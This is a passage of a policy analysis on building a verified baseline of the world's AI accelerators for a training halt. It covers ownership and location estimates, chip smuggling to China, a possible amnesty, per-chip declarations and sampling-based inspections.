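The ownership data don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI introduced a separate dataset for location in October 2026, combining customs records with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains that the 72% share for the United States and the 10% share for China come from this dataset. The Washington think tank IFP puts the American share at roughly 75%. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the difference is about 600,000.

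The seven companies named in the ownership table are all American and own about 78% of the stock. If only 72% of the stock is in the United States, they must keep at least 6% of it abroad, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. This minimum is rough because the two datasets cover somewhat different periods, and the true figure is probably higher because other owners also have chips in the United States. A government that asked only for a list of chips on its own territory would miss the ones its companies keep abroad.

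#### Why China has several totals

The Chinese share is just over 5% in the ownership data, about half the share in the customs data. Both figures include Chinese-made chips, so those chips don't explain the difference. Of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own, about 400,000 come from official purchases of Nvidia chips and about 710,000 from Huawei's chips. This total excludes smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise the Chinese share to about 9%, close to the customs figure.

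Another estimate also includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk put everything available to them at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| What the total includes | H100e | Share of the world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases and Huawei chips, end of 2025 | 1.1 million | 5.5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Chips in China, from customs and production data | – | about 10% |
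| Chips that Chinese companies own or rent anywhere | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 14% (9–24%) |

These counts could all be right at once. The number of chips located in China is the most useful for a baseline, because it shows how many the Chinese government could let inspectors see. The rented chips are in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere, so inspectors would need those governments' permission to visit them.

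#### What customs records cannot separate

Customs officers record goods under standard codes that cannot separate GPUs and AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to the trade-data site World Trade Atlas. The code for processors and controllers covered $304 billion of world imports in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Nvidia sold a little over a million data-center GPUs that year. Even at $30,000 each, they would have made up about a tenth of that trade, and many crossed borders inside servers, which have a different code.

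To estimate a country's stock from import records, an analyst has to judge which shipments are likely to contain accelerators and then convert the value of those shipments into a number of chips. The conversion depends on uncertain prices, as do estimates from Nvidia's revenue. Import records also include chips that later go to another country. A processor made in Taiwan, mounted in a server in Mexico and installed in Texas appears in the import records of both Mexico and the United States. Hong Kong is one of the largest importers of processors, but it re-exports many of them.

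Importing and exporting countries can also record different values for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. A national share based on only one country's records could therefore be badly wrong. After a server clears customs, no further record shows whether it went to a data center, a warehouse or a reseller.

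### Buildings

Analysts at Epoch AI find individual data centers by following news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. They sometimes discover one site while looking for another. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for recently cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

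Warehouses and factories can look much like data centers from above. According to Epoch AI, three features together usually distinguish a modern AI data center: large cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. In the United States, builders normally need an air-quality permit for the diesel generators. The permit file often gives the site's address and owner, and the number and size of the generators. Company documents sometimes give the power capacity and number of GPUs, as a report by the developer Crusoe did for a large data center in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI.

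#### From cooling fans to chips

Unless a company discloses its chips, the analysts estimate them in two steps:

power for computing = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing / power per chip

They estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. Their figure for power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

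The method is often less precise than that. About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site estimated at 500,000 H100-equivalents could easily have 360,000 or 700,000. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, before correcting the figure. They compare several sources where they can. For the Abilene site, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

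Uncertainty about the type of chip adds further error. A site with 100 megawatts for computing could run about 68,000 H100s, or 48,000 B200s, which count as 120,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts can't see the chips from above, so they usually infer the type from the date and from what the owner was buying at the time. They take the purchases from the ownership data, and for xAI they used the site estimates to work out ownership, so the two datasets are not fully independent checks on each other.

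#### How much of the stock has an address

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. By late November, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. Its early November estimate put coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. If the world's stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, 45% coverage would leave 11 million not assigned to any site. Even 78% coverage would leave 4.4 million, which is 55 times the number that could safely go missing under a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

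Most of these chips are probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has tried to find. The survey concentrates on large American sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Even one site that small can matter, because 67 megawatts of B200s would provide 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year. Satellite images are also less useful for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Trainiums.

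The gap between owners and buildings varies greatly from company to company. A site list that Epoch AI published in June 2026, before it added about forty more, allows a comparison for the end of 2025:

| Company | H100e it owned | H100e at the listed sites | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 550,000 | 560,000 | all |
| Google | about 5 million | 940,000 | 19% |
| CoreWeave | 781,000 in operation | 40,000 | 5% |

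CoreWeave's total is among the most reliable in the ownership data, but the list located only one in twenty of its chips. The company's filings disclose the size of its fleet but not where the chips are. The two numbers for xAI match closely because both come from the same two data centers. The list also contains a leftover test entry with the same figures as Google's Omaha site. Including it in a total would have counted 140,000 H100-equivalents twice by May 2026.

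Even less is publicly known about China's sites. Epoch AI also keeps a list of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers around the world. When the Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on clusters up to July 2025, its staff labeled the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and information scarce. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters. Epoch AI has since examined two Chinese sites, one belonging to Alibaba and one to Huawei, which had roughly 130,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Together, that is a little over a tenth of the 2 million that China would have if its share were 10%.

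### Owner, host and user

The data center in Abilene shows why an address and an owner may not be enough to identify who is training a model. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site, Oracle bought the chips, and OpenAI rents them. A register of owners would not include OpenAI, although it uses more than a million H100-equivalents there.

Four of the five largest known sites had at least one outside user:

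| Site | H100e, November 2026 | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Ownership can also be shared. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for convenience. A treaty would need a rule for shared ownership, which could require the company with day-to-day control of the chips to declare them and name the co-owners.

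Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, from all sources. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. Together they used about 6.1 million, or 30% of the world stock, so a halt that bound only these developers would not cover the other 70%.

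Use is also harder to estimate than ownership. OpenAI has published its total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but the 90% interval for its computing power is still 1.25 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents. For Google DeepMind the interval is 1 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips among its laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Users can change quickly. Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, which is owned by its competitor SpaceXAI.

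Sometimes the public record names neither the owner nor the user of a data center. DayOne's Nusajaya data center in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, but Epoch AI's list left its owner and user blank. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* takes the customer to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same article estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power.

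#### Which of them a halt must reach

A halt has to bind the host and the owner first. The host can let inspectors in, and the owner has the invoices and serial numbers and can cut off a customer's access. If both cooperate, inspectors can monitor the chips whoever is using them. If a treaty bound only the users, inspectors would have to follow them from one cloud company to the next.

Owners' records are not enough because one user can rent from many owners. A developer who rented 2,000 H100s from each of 40 cloud companies would have the 80,000 needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but each company would see only a medium-sized customer. Inspectors could detect this only by adding up rentals across companies and treating subsidiaries and intermediaries as part of the same customer. Because customers change often, this information could sensibly go in a separate, frequently updated register, while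 the baseline records owners and sites.

US export controls already take into account who uses chips, not just who owns them. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes certain chip exports to China depend on the recipient screening its remote users. The rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to ChinaTalk, this rule classifies customers by their ultimate parent company, covers intermediaries that knowingly serve Chinese firms, and treats data centers that refuse to identify their customers as possible violators.

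The rule would need changes before it could be used for a halt. It does not cover data centers in the United States, where most of the chips are. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, and officials can check that use only by finding out what the chips are doing. Its threshold would suit some training limits better than others, because 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, which is just under a limit of 10^25 FLOP but more than nine times a limit of 10^24.

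## Chips that left the official records

Diversion is the movement of a chip from its recorded buyer or site to an unrecorded one. It does not change the world total, because the chip is already in the sales figures, though under the wrong owner and often in the wrong country. The best-studied example is the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

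The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and eight times the 80,000 chips that could safely go missing under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. It covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Analysts can count smuggled chips when the chips leave legitimate channels, and again when dealers in China sell them. Almost every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two counts should roughly agree.

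To count the chips that left the official records, Epoch AI listed criminal charges and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the computing power. Few of the allegations have been through a court. In one that has, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling charges involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from that case.

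A simplified version of the calculation shows where the wide range comes from. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. A further reduction of a fifth, for inaccurate reports, leaves 153,000. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have noticed:

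| Assumed detection rate | Implied total in H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full model, which draws each uncertain value at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone explains most of the interval's width. The evidence for that rate is thin. Epoch AI's median of 25% relies on studies in which investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion cases and 33% of corporate fraud cases. Epoch AI expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than drug smugglers because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. A note to the estimate gives the upper end of the detection range as 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the lowest total in the table but not the highest.

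Epoch AI estimates the sales in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Many dealt in dozens of chips at a time, but one seller described an order for 2,000. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers operated that year and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips.

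If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips in a year, they would have sold 120,000 in total. Epoch AI also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and buyers arrange the rest themselves, which would raise the total to 146,000. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the two counts. Its interval is narrower than that of either count, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. Five cases appear in both lists, but they involve only about 9,000 H100-equivalents. Cases missing from both lists would matter more. A government agency that bought chips through its own shell company might never deal with a reseller who talks to reporters, and if prosecutors also missed the purchase, both counts would be too low. Such an agency would also be among the buyers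 most likely to attempt a secret training run.

### Earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

| Year | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
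| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips are 24% to 30% higher than CNAS's for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025, but 54% higher in computing power in both years, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. For 2024, it assumes that about 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in CNAS's estimate, and that most of the rest were A100s, which are much slower. For 2025, it estimates that roughly half were Blackwells, which the Financial Times described as the most sought-after chips on the Chinese market, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

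All three ranges overlap, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers that the defendants meant for Chinese customers, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. Epoch AI converts this into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

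The number of servers that reached China is less certain. Prosecutors valued only part of the diverted shipments, at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025, but they also say that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The two ends of that range differ by about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. The court has reportedly moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S.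 Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the alleged conduct broke the company's rules and that the company is cooperating with the government. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that Supermicro said in August that an independent review had concluded its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

If the charges are true, Supermicro's sales records listed the servers' actual buyer but the wrong final location. A site visit was not a reliable check either. According to the indictment, Sun lied to a US official who had come to inspect servers in storage, when the real ones were already in China.

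### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Prosecutors have not announced charges against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The suspicion rests largely on a discrepancy in press reports quoted by Epoch AI: Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Most of the other 50,000 appear to be Blackwells, so together they would provide as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, that could be more than can safely go unaccounted for worldwide.

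Inspectors in a halt would make the same subtraction and have the same trouble interpreting it. The GPUs may be in China, but they may also be in a warehouse, at a site Nvidia didn't visit, or with a lawful buyer. The purchases are uncertain too. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* gives a reported total of $4.8 billion between June 2024 and February 2026, although Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. If both dates are right, the later chips came from earlier orders or through other sellers.

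The investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. The US Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police a month later, according to the Justice Department's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, which in practice cuts them off from advanced US chips.

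Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said inspections by US and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Malaysia's trade ministry has since said that it "has never cleared" the company and that its visits were routine, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to count its GPUs but didn't say how many it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Seventeen months after the first official site check, there was still no agreed public count of the company's GPUs.

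Other cases have grown since Epoch AI published its estimate in April. Singapore has charged a company director over purchases of 917 servers from the firm Aperia. At eight chips per server, those would hold about 7,300 chips. Malaysian customs officers intercepted at least five illicit shipments of advanced chips in 2026, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed*. Such discoveries don't necessarily raise the estimate of 660,000, because Epoch AI already assumed that about three quarters of smuggling had gone unnoticed. If investigators keep finding large cases from 2024 and 2025, the detection rate may turn out to be higher than 25%.

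### Governments that don't know what they have

On November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips found in a Shanghai data center was one it had delivered to a customer in Malaysia. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers and said it had obtained export permits and a promise not to resell to restricted destinations. The rack has the computing power of about 180 H100s, more than twice what is needed to finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in a year.

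Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced US chips, but it requires none to import them. In Singapore, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government also lacks full information on where the chips went and that the United States had not supplied everything Singapore asked for, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

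These governments could submit false declarations in good faith. Malaysia might list chips that have already left, because its customs records show them arriving. China might omit chips that came in under another description. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of smuggled chips, but their owners have reason to keep them off any list that American officials might see. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, a Chinese declaration that covered only the 1.1 million H100-equivalents from official purchases and Huawei would leave out more than a third of the chips in the country.

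If Beijing declared too few chips, inspectors could not tell from the number alone whether it was lying or badly informed. A treaty that treated every shortfall as cheating would punish governments for smuggling they had no part in. But if ignorance were always an acceptable excuse, a government that wanted to cheat would use it. The parties could partly solve this by letting governments correct their first declarations and requiring them to explain each large correction with serial numbers and the holders' names.

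### The case for and against an amnesty

Private holders would still have to come forward, and they have much to lose. Conspiring to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. A company can also lose its premises on suspicion alone. After the blacklisting, the data center operator DayOne told lenders it would end its 18-megawatt contract with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit within 90 days, as Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* reports. If all that power ran B200s, about 8,700 chips, equivalent to 22,000 H100s, would have to move. Such enforcement can make a baseline worse, because inspectors then have to find chips whose location they used to know.

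Under an amnesty, holders could declare illegally acquired chips by a deadline without being punished for how they got them. An inventory has to record where a chip is, regardless of whether its owner broke US export law. Each declaration could also correct two errors. If a company in Shanghai reported the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled GPUs, inspectors could add them to China's total and stop looking for them in Malaysia.

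Immunity alone would probably attract few holders if they had to give up their chips. At 2025 prices, 660,000 H100-equivalents cost between $10 billion and $17 billion, depending on the mix of chip models. The parties would have to buy the chips or let holders keep them under monitoring.

Even a successful amnesty might leave enough undeclared chips to violate the halt. Holders would have to declare 88% of the smuggled stock to bring the undeclared remainder down to 80,000 H100-equivalents, if Epoch AI's median estimate is right. The share ranges from 72% to 95% across Epoch's interval. Companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time from one dealer, and even one such order could be enough to violate a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

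Several objections carry weight:

- **Fairness and leverage.** Washington would be forgiving the largest known breach of its export controls, and letting Chinese companies keep what the controls were meant to deny them. Companies that obeyed the rules and went without chips would have reason to feel cheated.
- **More smuggling beforehand.** Dealers who expect an amnesty have an incentive to bring in as many chips as they can before it begins. Negotiators can limit this by covering only chips that reached their holder before a date already past when they announce the offer.
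- **The wrong people respond.** A cloud company with an awkward purchase history may come forward, but a government with a secret cluster will not. It could even declare some of its hidden chips to make the rest of its declaration look honest.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, since a determined violator would not come forward under any amnesty. An amnesty would still close many gaps in the records that have innocent or merely commercial causes, so inspectors could spend their time on the rest. For a halt, that is probably worth more than punishing past buyers. The immunity should cover possession but not organized smuggling, so that cases like the one against Liaw could continue. It would also have to bind the United States, because a promise from Beijing would not protect a Chinese company from American prosecutors or another blacklisting.

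Holders also need a reason not to ignore the offer, and suppliers' records could provide one. Investigators requested Nvidia's sales records a month before they visited Megaspeed, and Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns resellers that officials may review their transactions before contacting them. If manufacturers gave inspectors the chips' serial numbers before the amnesty began, a holder who stayed silent would know that someone was already looking for the chips. The amnesty's deadline should fall before governments submit their first declarations, so that they can include any chips it brings in.

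## Collecting declarations and checking them on site

A usable declaration has one entry for each chip, which inspectors can compare with the manufacturer's records and with the chip itself. If a company declared only "100,000 Nvidia H200s, Texas", inspectors could count the chips in the building, but they couldn't tell whether another company, or the same company under another name, would present some of the same chips at a different site the following week.

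### One entry per chip

Seven fields are enough for the baseline:

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact product, such as Nvidia H200 | Converting the entry into H100-equivalents |
| Serial number | Number the manufacturer gave the chip | Matching the entry with other lists |
| Holder | Company that owns the chip, and its parent | Adding up an owner's chips across sites |
| Operator | Company that runs the building | Arranging access |
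| Address | Building, hall, rack and position in the server | Finding the chip quickly |
| Status | Installed, boxed, in repair, in transit or awaiting destruction | Explaining why a chip isn't in a rack |
| Date | Day the entry describes | Comparing lists for the same day |

All companies should declare the chips they held on the same cut-off date, even if they file weeks later. Otherwise, if a seller lists its stock as of January 1, sells 5,000 chips on January 10, and the buyer lists its stock as of January 15, both lists will include those chips. With the two listing dates reversed, neither list will include them.

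The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires serial numbers only "where available", so an operator who claimed to have no numbers for 10,000 chips could show inspectors the same 10,000 at two sites. Inspectors could prevent this by attaching their own numbered, tamper-evident tags to any chip without a readable number.

Baker describes a stricter system as an illustration, not a recommendation. States would have to ensure that every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and declare the machines that make the chips. Data-center chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites, destruction facilities and, for a limited time, vehicles moving between them. If inspectors found a rack of accelerators anywhere else, it would be a violation regardless of what the owner intended to do with it.

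Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to have fewer sites to visit. Inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and the agreement's technical body could tell a government to move its chips into fewer buildings. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving the chips would make later inspections easier but create many opportunities to lose some on the way, so it would be safer to record the serial numbers first.

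### Reading a chip's identity

Inspectors can identify an accelerator in three ways, which differ in how easy they are to fake.

The simplest check is to read the label on the board or module, which usually requires opening the server. Reading the label takes a minute, but anyone with a printer can copy it.

Software can collect serial numbers faster. Nvidia's standard management program displays a serial number for each data-center GPU, along with a second identifier that doesn't appear on any label. GPUs on the same board can share a serial number, so the declaration should include both identifiers. AMD and Huawei have similar programs for their accelerators. An operator could export the numbers of 100,000 chips in an afternoon. But the export comes from the operator's own computers, so a dishonest operator could change it.

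The third way is a cryptographic test. Some chips contain a private key, a secret number that the owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key the manufacturer has on record for that chip. A chip with a copied label would fail this test. According to Scher and Thiergart, the H100 has such a key, but it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it. They suspect that the most capable states could extract keys from existing chips.

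Less is public about Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums, most of which the two companies have installed in their own data centers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks where its TPUs are to guard against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Tracking would be difficult without a way to tell the chips apart, so Google can probably supply identifiers, but outsiders would need its help to read them.

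### Who files, and how the lists fit together

Chip designers know which serial numbers they shipped and to whom. Server makers know which chips they put into each server and who bought it. Owners know where the servers are now. States can compel all three groups to report, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states submit the register.

A state should not simply add up what its companies report and pass on the total. If owners and suppliers file separately, analysts can match the two lists by serial number. Suppose a designer shipped 1 million chips and owners declare 985,000. Subtraction gives a gap of 15,000, but matching might show this:

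| Result of matching | Serial numbers | Entries in owners' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by one owner | 975,000 | 975,000 |
| Declared by two owners | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Unknown to the designer | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Declared by nobody | 21,000 | 0 |

The real gap is 21,000 chips, but double entries and unknown numbers make it look 6,000 smaller in the total. Each row needs a different response. Double entries are often recent sales that both buyer and seller listed. Unknown numbers may come from typing errors, counterfeits or chips the designer left off its own list. To trace the 21,000 missing chips, investigators would start with the server makers, who can name the first buyer.

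Scher and colleagues would collect the previous few years' sales records from designers, server makers and distributors. They argue that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through suppliers that kept records. They would give national authorities the complete records but suggest that spot checks could be enough for foreign inspectors. Between rivals, spot checks are a weak arrangement because an inspector who sees only a sample of the sales can't calculate how many chips are missing. Inspectors could instead receive every serial number without prices or customers' names, and ask for a name only when a chip is missing.

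New chips are easier to register. The draft calls for monitors to follow each one from fabrication to its installation in a declared cluster. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. New chips would then be added to the register from factory records, and owners would have to declare only the chips that existed before the agreement.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

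No known law required a declaration of this kind in early December 2026. The closest precedent is President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, under which anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2025, his administration also announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, Biden's system of worldwide limits on chip exports, days before most companies had to comply.

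The remaining US requirements apply to exports. Besides the monthly reports under the November 2026 rule, exporters must submit certifications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. Lawfare reports that the January 2026 rule for these chips also caps each chip's shipments to China at half its US sales.

License files are a poor substitute for an inventory because they record approvals rather than deliveries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. An analyst who treated the approvals as deliveries would have wrongly counted hundreds of thousands of chips as being in China.

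The Chip Security Act would go further, but it was still a bill. Lawmakers were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill, and an advocate quoted in Marketplace put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%. In the version that Rehman examined, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. If it chose on-site audits, they would only have to be "periodic". Rehman objects that the audits might not be a surprise, so a company could move chips in or out before the auditors arrive.

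In the European Union, data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts must report to a European database every year. This threshold is low, equal to the power needed for about 500 H100s. Operators report the site's location, owner, operator and energy use, which would give inspectors a good list of addresses, but they don't have to list accelerators by serial number. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must also notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but they don't have to declare the hardware under that rule.

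China licenses commercial data centers as telecommunications businesses and requires providers of public generative AI services to register their algorithms. Neither procedure was designed to produce a list of accelerators. Chinese authorities may have much better information than they publish, but a foreign inspector could not rely on it without seeing the underlying records.

### Baseline inspections in the missile treaties

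The United States and the Soviet Union have checked each other's weapons declarations on site before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and sites. From the 30th to the 90th day after the treaty took effect, each side could visit the other's listed sites to check the numbers. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, also provided for inspections to confirm the first exchange of data. Its successor, New START, gave every covered missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, much like a serial number in a chip register.

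According to Baker, inspections under these treaties mostly involved simple measurements, and the systems have had no known major failure. However, the United States did not accuse Russia of building a missile that the INF Treaty banned until about five years after development began. Baker argues that this was probably still early enough to prevent a substantial military advantage.

The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty, few enough for inspectors to count them all. A stock of 20 million accelerators is more than 7,000 times as large, and chips are much easier to carry away. At former missile plants, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray any departing vehicle large enough to hold a relevant missile, but a GPU fits in a backpack. Inspectors at a data center can still use the general method of the missile treaties, but they have to check samples of the chips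 and watch people as well as trucks.

### From the list to the floor

Someone who wants to hide chips that appear in a supplier's records can either leave them out of the declaration or declare them at a site where they no longer are. Analysts will find an omission when they compare the declaration with the supplier's records. If the location is false, the totals will still match, so only a visit to the site will show that the chips are gone.

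Inspectors therefore draw entries at random from the declaration and ask to see those particular chips. They must receive the complete list before the draw, so that the operator cannot adjust it afterwards, and the operator must not know the selection in advance. How many they need to check follows from a standard approximation:

n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of chips to check, N is the number of entries on the list, and d is the smallest number of missing chips that inspectors want to be able to detect. β is the risk they accept of finding none of the missing chips, so β is 0.05 for a 95% chance of detection.

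For a site with 100,000 declared chips, the formula gives:

| Missing chips (d) | Checks needed (n) | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 2,950 | 3% |
| 10 | about 25,900 | 26% |

If 1,000 chips are missing, each check has a 1% chance of exposing one. The chance that 300 checks expose none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With a tenth as many missing chips, inspectors need about ten times as many checks. Baker uses a simpler formula that allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice. It gives almost the same result for the first two rows and about 30,000 for the third.

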